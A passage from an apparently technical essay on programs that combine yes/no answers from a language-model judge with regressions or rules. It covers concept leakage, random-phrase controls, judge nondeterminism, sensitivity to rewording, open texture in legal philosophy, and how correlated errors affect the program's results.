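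A hybrid program with a frozen judge (a language model whose weights stay fixed) resembles the sequential method, because the judge is not trained on the outcome and the regression learns from the judge's answers afterwards. This removes most of the problem in the table, but perhaps not all of it. For every concept, the sequential model did as well as the true labels or better, by up to 0.09. Its soft scores may have carried a little extra information, such as how severe a sign was.

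*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the resulting trade-off. A combiner that learns from the concept probabilities instead of the true concepts predicts labels better, but the concepts become less accurate and correcting them works less well. One cause is a list of concepts that leaves out something the task needs, because the model can then predict labels better by passing the missing information through another concept.

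### How to measure it

The usual definition of leakage compares a concept's score $\hat{C}$ with its true value $C$. If $Y$ is the outcome, the score leaks when

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess for four kinds of image model, each trained once. It was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a variant with probabilistic concepts. An energy-based model had only 0.002, but that model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not show that a model uses its concepts.

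Mutual information is also hard to estimate when the scores are continuous. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their estimate depended on the classifier they used to compute it.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a more practical measure. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one with people's labels and one with the model's scores. If the scores predict better than the labels, they must contain something extra. With $\mathrm{gap}_\ell$ for the difference in F1, the measure is

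$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,\,0)$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the largest possible value 1.

One task was to predict a celebrity's sex from 39 other attributes of a photograph. A bottleneck trained on people's labels had a LEAK of 0.41. Another, trained on yes/no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that reads images and text, had a LEAK of 0.99, although both predicted sex equally well, with an F1 of 0.95. The network that learned to imitate LLaVA-Phi3's yes/no answers passed unrounded scores to the combiner. This is a reason to be cautious about programs that replace the judge with a small trained network to save computation. Leakage also depends heavily on the task. On the bird photographs, no model in the comparison had a LEAK above 0.10.

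The November 2026 paper *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a simpler test. Its author, Seokhun Park, gave each training image the concept labels of another image and retrained the models. The shuffled labels have the same frequencies and occur in the same combinations, but they no longer describe their images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than guessing.

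On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where guessing is right 1% of the time, shuffling reduced the accuracy of a bottleneck with hard answers from 62.0% to 1.0%. The other main model in the test uses CLIP, a network that places images and texts in the same embedding space, to score how well each image matches each concept. Park shuffled these scores in the same way. The model was right 65.3% of the time with the shuffled scores and 64.8% with the correct ones, so its accuracy did not depend on whether the scores belonged to the right images.

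### Meaningless phrases as a control

The CLIP result is less strange than it looks. Let $z$ be an image's embedding, with $d$ numbers in it, and let $c_k$ be the embedding of the $k$-th phrase. The score for the phrase is the dot product $c_k \cdot z$. An ordinary classifier without concepts computes $v \cdot z$ for some direction $v$. If there are $d$ phrases and none of their embeddings is a combination of the others, there are weights $w_k$ for which

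$$v = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad v \cdot z = \sum_k w_k\,(c_k \cdot z)$$

This holds for every $v$, so a combiner with enough phrases can copy any such classifier exactly, even if the phrases are unrelated to the task.

With fewer phrases the copy is only approximate, but it can still be good. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) tested this with random phrases from an English dictionary, using embeddings of 512 numbers. On ten kinds of everyday object, 60 random phrases gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for 60 phrases that a language model had written for the task.

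Their own model, the Concept Flow Model, makes random phrases less useful by dividing its phrases among the branching points of a decision tree. The tree is built by grouping classes with similar embeddings, for example into animals and vehicles. A language model then writes phrases for each class, and a regression picks the most useful ones for each branching point. The scores of those phrases determine the probability of each branch, and the probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned constant. To recognize a cat, the tree used phrases about fur and whiskers, while the flat model, which keeps all its phrases in a single list, also used "vehicle body paint".

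The table gives accuracy in percent. The flat model with suitable phrases is LaBo, an earlier system, and both models have the same total number of phrases on each task.

| Task | Phrases | No concepts | Flat, suitable | Flat, random | Tree, suitable | Tree, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (10 classes) | 60 | 94.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 76.5 |
| Everyday objects (100) | 200 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
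| Human actions | 202 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 |
| Birds | 400 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 52.2 | 65.7 | 47.1 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 400 | 75.3 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 64.9 |

On most of these tasks, random phrases come within a few points of the flat model's high accuracy, so that accuracy is weak evidence for its concepts. Birds are the exception, with a gap of 13 points. Replacing random phrases with suitable ones always raised accuracy more in the tree than in the flat model, and the tree was no less accurate than LaBo. Still, the tree kept most of its accuracy with random phrases on every task.

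The tree helps mainly because each prediction depends on fewer phrases, about 7 instead of 57 on the ten kinds of object. When Wang and Paschke gave each branching point as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the tree did about as well as the flat model. The scores can still be wrong when the path is short. For example, one of the phrases the tree used to recognize a belted kingfisher was "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph did not have.

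Random questions would be a useful control for hybrid programs too. A judge that answers accurately would say no to "Does the note mention a lighthouse?" for almost every patient, and a column of nearly all zeros gives a regression almost no information. Answers to irrelevant questions are more likely to help prediction in RLIE, because the judge's guess about the outcome can affect them. A program that still predicted well with random rules would be getting its accuracy from those guesses.

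### What hard answers remove, and what they cost

A short list of hard answers leaves little room for hidden information. Five yes/no answers can divide the inputs into at most $2^5 = 32$ groups, whatever information the judge used to answer. In the blue-and-white example, every bird gets a 0, so the hint disappears. A longer list leaves much more room, because 50 hard answers have more than a quadrillion possible combinations.

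Using hard answers usually lowers accuracy somewhat, as it did in CHiLL. In Park's experiments on three image tasks, bottlenecks with hard answers scored 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points lower than ones with soft answers. Soft answers may do better partly because they carry legitimate information about the judge's uncertainty, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that the soft scores leaked.

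Park's latent-class model recovers the lost accuracy without going back to soft answers. It learns which concepts tend to occur together, and its combiner still receives only zeros and ones. On the bird photographs it reached 72.4%, compared with 67.3% for the ordinary hard model and 67.5% for the soft one. With shuffled labels, its accuracy also fell to about chance.

A hard answer can still carry the wrong information if the judge's mistakes depend on the outcome. Suppose a judge is more likely to wrongly answer yes to "Does the patient have uncontrolled diabetes?" when the note describes someone who is very ill. The regression will then give the question extra weight because the answers partly measure how ill the patient is. Detecting this requires comparing the judge's answers with people's answers to the same question, as in the measure by Debole and colleagues. Freezing the judge does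 not prevent the problem, and shuffling the answers would not reveal it.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage makes models impractical, because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. For example, if nobody has labelled scales, a model restricted to the remaining concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles.

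Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and each concept has its own part of the representation, so that a person can correct that concept without disturbing the rest.

The main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the species correctly, while a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. The two models recognized the concepts about equally well. They also seemed to use them similarly, since on average 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species were the same in both. For comparison, two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

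The gain is so large that the leaky model must have been right, and the other one wrong, on at least a quarter of the photographs. This makes the similar weights less reassuring than they seem. The 500 unnamed numbers can together determine the predictions in those cases even if none has a large weight, and a person who reads only the named concepts cannot tell which cases they are. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain a prediction when its list of concepts is incomplete, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model.

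This argument is stronger for images than for text. Someone who finds that a program for hospital notes lacks an important question can often add it. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that some useful concepts are hard to put into words, and that general models may be unable to judge highly specialized ones. Even then, developers can give the program the extra information as a separate, named input, as Feng and colleagues did when they added four questions to a hospital's existing model. A reader can then see how much of each prediction comes from the questions.

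### Right results from wrong meanings

Leakage adds information to a concept. In a *reasoning shortcut*, a learned concept takes on a different meaning altogether, and the final results are still right. The escalation task from earlier shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be 1 if escalation was warranted and $e$ be 1 if the agent escalated. The agent acted correctly exactly when $w = e$, and

$$w = e \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad 1-w = 1-e$$

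A network that learned both concepts only from the final verdicts could therefore learn both backwards and still get every verdict right. The reversal would become apparent when a person corrected one of the two answers, because the correction would make the verdict wrong.

Concept labels are the main protection. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) note in *Concepts Worth Having* that without them, a bottleneck can learn concepts that do not match their names at all. Their method combines a vision-language model's embeddings with expert labels. It recognized concepts more accurately than models that relied on the vision-language model alone, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

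A frozen language model is much less prone to this kind of reversal, because it learned what "escalate" means from ordinary text and nobody adjusts it to fit the verdicts. But the search does adjust the questions, and if it selects them only by the final result, it can keep two badly worded questions whose errors cancel out on the training examples. SCOPE reduces this risk by requiring every change to be justified by the policy, but the model that writes the changes also judges whether they are justified.

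A related danger arises when features are named after they are learned, as in a sparse autoencoder. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that a convincing name can mislead people about what a text model has learned. They remove the concepts that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. If the targeted removal changes the prediction much more, the model relies on those concepts. They acknowledge that the test cannot show that the names are right. The test adds little for a regression on yes/no answers, because the weights already show which answers matter.

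### Can a person fix the result by fixing an answer?

If the answers mean what they say, replacing wrong ones with right ones should improve the predictions on average. Koh and colleagues found this in their simulations, and later experiments have used it as a test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Park ran it on ten kinds of everyday object with 143 concepts, setting up to 50 of them to their labelled values:

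| Model | No corrections | 10 concepts set | 50 concepts set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answers | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Hard answers, latent-class model | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| CLIP scores | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

The CLIP model got worse as it received more correct information, though nobody could have told from its accuracy before any corrections that it differed from the other models. Each correction overwrites a score that held useful hints about the image, like replacing the 0.2 in the bird example with the proper 0. Some of the drop may also come from how the experiment defined a correction. A similarity score has no natural value for "yes", so Park used the average score of the training images with the same label.

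In most bottlenecks, a correction changes only one answer. In the latent-class model, it also changes the model's estimates for the others. The model assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, in which the concepts occur with different probabilities. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of type $k$ before the correction and $L_k$ is the probability of the corrected answer within that type, the new probability is

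$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}$$

Park explains the idea with photographs of people, who wear earrings and necklaces together more often when they are dressed up. Suppose that half the people are dressed up, that 90% of them wear earrings and 80% a necklace, and that for everyone else the figures are 10% and 20%. The probability that someone in a photograph is wearing a necklace starts at 0.5. Once a reviewer confirms the earrings, the probability that the wearer is dressed up rises to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.74. This makes each correction more valuable, but a mistaken correction also spreads to other answers.

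Leaky models do not always resist correction. On the task with 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models improved when people's labels replaced their scores, while others hardly responded. Adding a term to the training objective made the unresponsive ones improve too. The term penalizes wrong predictions when all the concepts have their true values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x,\ \text{all concepts set to their true values})\big]$$

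The same term also worked on an ordinary network with no training to recognize the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of its internal values and overwrote them with the true concepts during training, which made the network correctable by people. When they weren't overwritten, those values also came to match the concepts fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the rest of the network was free to use anything in the image. A model that responds well to corrections can therefore use the right answers when it gets them, but its original prediction may not have depended on them.

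In the invented readmission program, correcting the answer about drug use always changes the total by 1.2, but whether this improves the prediction depends on whose answers were used to fit the weights. Suppose the weights were fitted to the answers of a judge that counts a single mention of cannabis at college as a history of drug use. The weight of 1.2 then reflects a broad group of patients, many of them at low risk. If a nurse who reserves yes for serious drug use corrects some of the answers to no, the patients still marked yes probably need a weight larger than 1.2.

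Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method of the three that makes a model interpretable, predictive and correctable at once. In a hybrid program, this would mean fitting the weights to people's answers and using the judge only for new cases. The weights would then match the meaning a person has in mind when correcting an answer, but people would have to answer every question for every training example, which is the work the judge was supposed to spare them.

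## Does a question in words have a fixed meaning?

The notation $\phi_k(x)$ treats a verbal predicate as a function, which always gives the same answer for the same input. In the refund program, the check `amount <= 200` behaves this way on any computer and in any year. But the answer to "Has the customer proved their identity?" can change when the program runs again, when someone rewords the question, when the provider updates the model, or when a different model judges it.

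### The same prompt, run again

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it picks among them. At temperature 0 it should pick the most probable one, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. Atil, Aykent and colleagues tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) by giving five hosted models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. One task asked whether a list of directions leads back to the start, which has two possible answers, like a verbal predicate. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of these questions, and Mixtral-8x7B, the least stable model, to 84.8%. On college mathematics, the figure for GPT-4o was 50%. Answers tended to be less stable when the replies were longer.

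Those models are old, but newer judges are not fully repeatable either. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. At temperature 0, two runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts 0.7% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges check replies to medical questions against yes/no criteria. The rates of disagreement between runs ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 8.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

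These rates are for single answers. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of differing between two runs, a program with ten questions gets at least one different answer on about 18% of its inputs ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). A different answer does not necessarily change the program's output, and SCOPE's programs changed their output on only 5–7% of samples over five runs.

Most of this variation comes from the way servers add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. According to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), changing batch sizes are the main reason hosted models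 give varying results. A verdict on one customer's refund can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A fixed seed does not prevent this because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If rounding shifts the difference between a judge's scores for "yes" and "no" by 0.01, the answer can flip only when the probability of "yes" was between 0.4975 and 0.5025. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that short answers and probabilities near 0 or 1 are less sensitive. A judge that reasons before it answers is more sensitive to rounding, because one changed early token can lead to a different argument. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests on 12 combinations of hardware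 and batch size, in which reasoning models' outputs diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens.

### The same question in other words

Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy. A language model wrote the new versions, and three people had to agree that each one kept the original's meaning, including its exceptions and the strength of its requirements. The measure of interest is how often rewording changes a verdict, beyond the changes that a rerun would cause anyway:

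$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{verdict changes after rewording}] - \Pr[\text{verdict changes on a rerun}]$$

For comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The table gives percentages of verdicts, and the three middle columns show $\Delta$.

| Judge | Rerun | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy made lenient |
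|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Synonyms did little harm with most judges, but the position of the exceptions affected all four small models. Rewording did not affect GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model, although its reruns differed about as often as those of GPT-5.4-mini. About a fifth of Gemini 3 Flash's replies to the equivalent rewordings were too malformed to read, a problem these figures do not reflect.

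Weng and colleagues' results suggest that judges respond more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the responses are comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest response to the lenient policy, at 32%, but even that was five times its largest response to rewording. Nearly all the verdicts that changed under the lenient policy changed in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. The stronger complaint is that judges are unstable even on clear cases, ones that people had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. Equivalent rewordings applied to these cases accounted for between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts, depending on the judge.

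*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also found that sentence structure mattered more than vocabulary. Rearranging the clauses of one prompt shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while using synonyms shifted them by 3 points, which could be chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found the most variation in tasks that call for interpretation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 64 prompts for each text and found that a model's answers often varied most on texts that people also disagreed about, though the pattern differed between models.

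Negation can also cause errors. One of Han and Kim's medical criteria passes a reply only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a reply containing only follow-up questions, explained correctly that the reply failed the criterion, and then recorded a pass. A hybrid program can avoid this by asking the judge whether the reply contains a follow-up question and negating the answer in code.

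### A new version or a different judge

Updating the model can change the answers even when the program stays the same. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Han and Kim measured how many answers change when a provider updates a model, and published rates are hard to find. Weng and colleagues recommend reporting the model version and the date along with a judge's verdicts.

An updated model is in effect a different judge, so the disagreement between judges gives a rough estimate, probably too high, of how much an update could change the answers. In Han and Kim's tests, three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did, although the two groups also differed in model size.

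Different judges disagree far more often than one judge disagrees with itself. In Weng and colleagues' study, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of the records. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models and asked five open-weight judges whether chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented on over 85%. It is hard to judge whether a reply such as a recipe indicates that desire, but narrower questions also cause problems. QA-Emb's judges, for example, counted chemistry papers as math research.

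### What developers can hold constant

Developers can prevent much of this variation. They can pin the model version by requesting a dated release instead of the latest one. This prevents unannounced updates until the provider retires the release, but the server may still add numbers in a different order each time. Developers can also keep the prompt fixed, but the answers still depend on the wording someone happened to choose, and nobody sees what another wording would have given.

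Developers who run an open-weight model locally control both its version and the server. Atil and colleagues got identical results on every run when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that software that gives the same result for any batch size slows the main calculations by about 20%, and its results can still differ between types of processor. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, is designed to remove that difference too.

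With all these precautions, a condition written in words can be a function in the programmer's sense. But a different judge would still compute a different function from the same words, and the words may not determine which function is right.

### Cases that the words never settled

Even if a hospital's judge always gives the same answer about each discharge note, it still has to decide whether cannabis at college is "a history of drug use". The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called the underlying problem *open texture* in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a predicate has open texture if there could be a case in which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the predicate applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows gigantic or comes back from the dead. Nobody has settled whether such a creature is a cat because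 nobody has needed to. A more realistic example is "mother", which became open when technology allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which more precise rules can fix. For example, people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 meters. Open texture remains after any such agreement, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a case might turn out strange.

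Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, because science can discover what gold is. On that view, "diabetes" may have a definite boundary even if "drug use" does not. A recent critique, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not properly separate what a word means from what people can know. That distinction matters for a hybrid program because a better judge could discover a hidden answer only if one exists.

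The best-known legal example comes from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars but may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a *penumbra* of debatable cases. The debatable cases cannot be decided by logic, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Hart called this "a fresh choice between open alternatives". According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), he considered some of this freedom useful because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation.

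Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the case of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, which Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. The example suggests that even an apparently clear case can depend on the purpose of the rule. In a hybrid program, the judge often receives only the question and the input. The question "Does the patient have a history of drug use?" doesn't state the hospital's purpose, yet whether cannabis at college should count may depend on whether the hospital wants to anticipate withdrawal symptoms or to find patients who will miss appointments.

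When a judge must answer yes or no, its answer doesn't record any doubt about such cases. If it answers yes about the cannabis, the program records a 1 and adds 1.2 to the total, exactly as it does for a patient with a long heroin addiction. An answer of 0.5 would show some doubt, but it could mean either that the note is unclear about what the patient took, which a phone call might resolve, or that the facts are clear but it is uncertain whether the word applies to them.

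Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe the general problem in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books depicting "sex acts", to comply with a state law. People and institutions also often settle what open terms mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ because they do this on a vast scale, their users tend to treat the answers as final, and there is usually no named author to question or procedure for appeal. A hybrid program at least records which question the judge answered, so a reader can find the decision, but the record does not show that the judge had to choose a meaning.

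A Thai bar examination shows that the problem can persist even when every judge is consistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models agreed on which citation was missing from a candidate's answer, but the marking rules did not specify how to grade the omission. In all three disputed cases, one examiner graded strictly, the other two graded generously, and the models' grades fell in between. Because the models agreed with each other, comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

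### Rewriting a rule until the judges agree

Some researchers treat disagreement as a fault in the wording. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how much people with different perspectives would disagree about which actions comply with it. He et al. rewrite rules to reduce disagreement.

They prompted one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, to read each rule in 12 different ways, modelled on principles of legal interpretation. A narrow reading keeps to the text, for example, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. If $P_s(y)$ is the share of the readings that give verdict $y$ on conversation $s$, the disagreement is the entropy

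$$D(s) = -\sum_y P_s(y)\log_2 P_s(y)$$

The disagreement score is 0 when all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules with the most disagreement. In one version, the model received three contested conversations and generated ten new wordings per round, and the program kept the wording with the lowest average disagreement. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original text.

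These are the best rewrites, in shortened form, with the average disagreement over 5,000 new conversations:

| The reply must originally … | After rewriting, it must … | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
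| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement almost vanished, partly because the rewritten rules require something different. A soup recipe does not discourage torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original first rule, but it clearly obeys the new version. The first three rewrites all turn a duty into a prohibition that almost any ordinary reply satisfies, though most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning for these rewrites. As He and colleagues acknowledge, greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Hybrid programs face a further danger, because a question with the same answer for nearly every input produces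 no disagreement but is useless to the combiner.

Han and Kim tested whether judges who agree more with each other also agree more with people. They split the marking guides of three benchmarks into 75 separate items and had five judges apply each item to a sample of texts. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote the 23 most contested items without seeing any human marks. As a control, it rewrote 23 other items in the same way. These are the results for the first benchmark, which consists of news summaries:

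| Marking guide | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into a list of items | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| List with contested items rewritten | **0.646** | 0.494 |
| List with other items rewritten | 0.572 | **0.516** |

The first score is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second, Kendall's tau, measures how similarly the judges and the experts rank the summaries. Rewriting the contested items increased agreement among the judges (the interval for the gain is 0.046 to 0.092) but did not detectably increase their agreement with the experts. On the other two benchmarks, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim set in advance.

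This is probably because disagreement shows where a text has several readings, but not which one the experts meant. An editor that sees only the disagreement can choose a reading and state it clearly, and the judges will then agree on it even if it is wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear items, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those items should mean.

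### What to do with an unclear case

The simplest remedy is to add definitions. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), two models marked up texts less accurately when the prompt left out the detailed guidelines. The hospital could specify that "drug use" covers illegal drugs and misused prescriptions within the past five years. This would settle most cases of cannabis at college, but someone would then have to decide whether taking a relative's painkiller once is misuse. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) attributes to Hart the observation that ambiguity in law likewise persists despite added definitions. Lawmakers also leave some terms open on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives the examples of "reasonable" and "fair", which let courts decide case by case, and argues that such terms can't be broken down into well-defined factors.

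When a term has separable parts, splitting the question makes it easier to find the part in dispute. A program could ask separately whether the patient used illegal drugs and whether the use was recent, then combine the answers in code. But splitting alone may not produce agreement. In Han and Kim's tests, it slightly reduced agreement among the judges on two benchmarks and barely changed it on the third. Their judges still gave one overall score, so a program that asks each question separately might do better.

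Another option is to let the judge abstain. The refund program could treat an unclear case separately:

```python
answer = judge("Has the customer proved their identity?", conversation,
               options=["yes", "no", "unclear"])
if answer == "unclear":
    return "pass to a human agent"
```

This makes the open case visible if the judge recognizes it. *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that even the best models sometimes give implausible answers when they must answer yes or no to whether a legal term applies. Developers can also look for unclear cases by asking several judges, or one judge in several wordings, and flagging the inputs on which the answers differ. That check would have flagged many ordinary cases with clear records in Weng and colleagues' study, because rewording changed the verdicts, but it would have missed the Thai examination answers, on which all the models agreed.

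Sending the case to a person takes the most time, but that person can explain the decision and answer for it. The decision can also serve as a precedent, which in Hart's account of law guides later disputes on the same point. The hospital could add "cannabis use limited to college does not count" to its question, and the judge could then apply the ruling to every later note. Because this addition changes the question's wording, the hospital would need to rerun the old notes to see which other answers it had changed.

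## What do wrong answers do to the program's result?

A judge sometimes gets a question wrong even when it has a clear right answer. If a note records a long heroin addiction and the judge answers no to the question about drug use, the readmission program underestimates that patient's risk. Wrong answers in the training data distort the program's weights, and therefore its predictions for later patients, even those whose answers are all correct.

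### Errors in a single case

Suppose a judge answers each question correctly for 95% of inputs. If its errors on different questions are independent, all its answers are right for 77% of inputs with five questions ($0.95^5$) and 60% with ten. Without assuming independence, we can only say that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances (the *union bound*), which is 25% for five questions and 50% for ten. The chance reaches this bound when no two errors fall on the same input. If the errors always fall on the same inputs, all five answers are right for 95% of inputs.

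How often an error changes the result depends on the combiner. The refund program pays only if three answers are all yes and the amount is within the limit. With independent errors of 5%, a customer with a small claim who meets all three conditions gets the refund 86% of the time. One who meets the other two but has not proved their identity gets it 4.5% of the time, because the judge has to be wrong about identity and right about the rest. Joining conditions with "and" therefore makes wrongful refusals common and wrongful payments rare. This suits the shop, since a wrongful refusal usually leads only to a second request for proof or some extra work for a human agent. Joining conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. If a program rejects a message for breaking any one of several rules, each added rule makes it more likely that a good message will be rejected.

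In a decision tree, only the answers along one path affect the result. The tuberculosis tree has five questions, but no patient gets more than three. If the judge overlooks that a patient is coughing up blood, and the patient has no swollen lymph nodes, the tree returns "not tuberculosis". The judge might also count the lost appetite of the patient with the runny nose as weight loss. That patient would take the wrong branch too, but would still get the right diagnosis if the judge answered no to the next two questions.

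One wrong answer often doesn't change a decision based on a weighted sum, because it moves the total by only one weight. Suppose the hospital phones every patient whose readmission probability is at least 0.3. A patient with three yes answers has a probability of 0.62, and getting any one of them wrong still leaves it at 0.33 or more, so the hospital still calls. A wrong answer about diabetes changes the decision only for patients with no history of drug use and no follow-up appointment. A wrong answer about drug use changes the decision unless the other two answers are both yes.

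### Errors with a common cause

A sum of many small weights should be even less affected by wrong answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose a customer pastes in a friend's message that asks for a refund, reports a broken blender and includes proof of identity. If the judge mistakes the message for the customer's own words, it gets three answers wrong at once. If errors were independent, a customer who meets none of the three conditions would get a refund in one conversation out of 8,000. If every error came from a misreading like this one, the rate would be one in 20.

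Asking several judges the same question and taking the majority answer has the same weakness. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

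The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If their errors had been independent and each judge's error rate had stayed the same, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people were divided.

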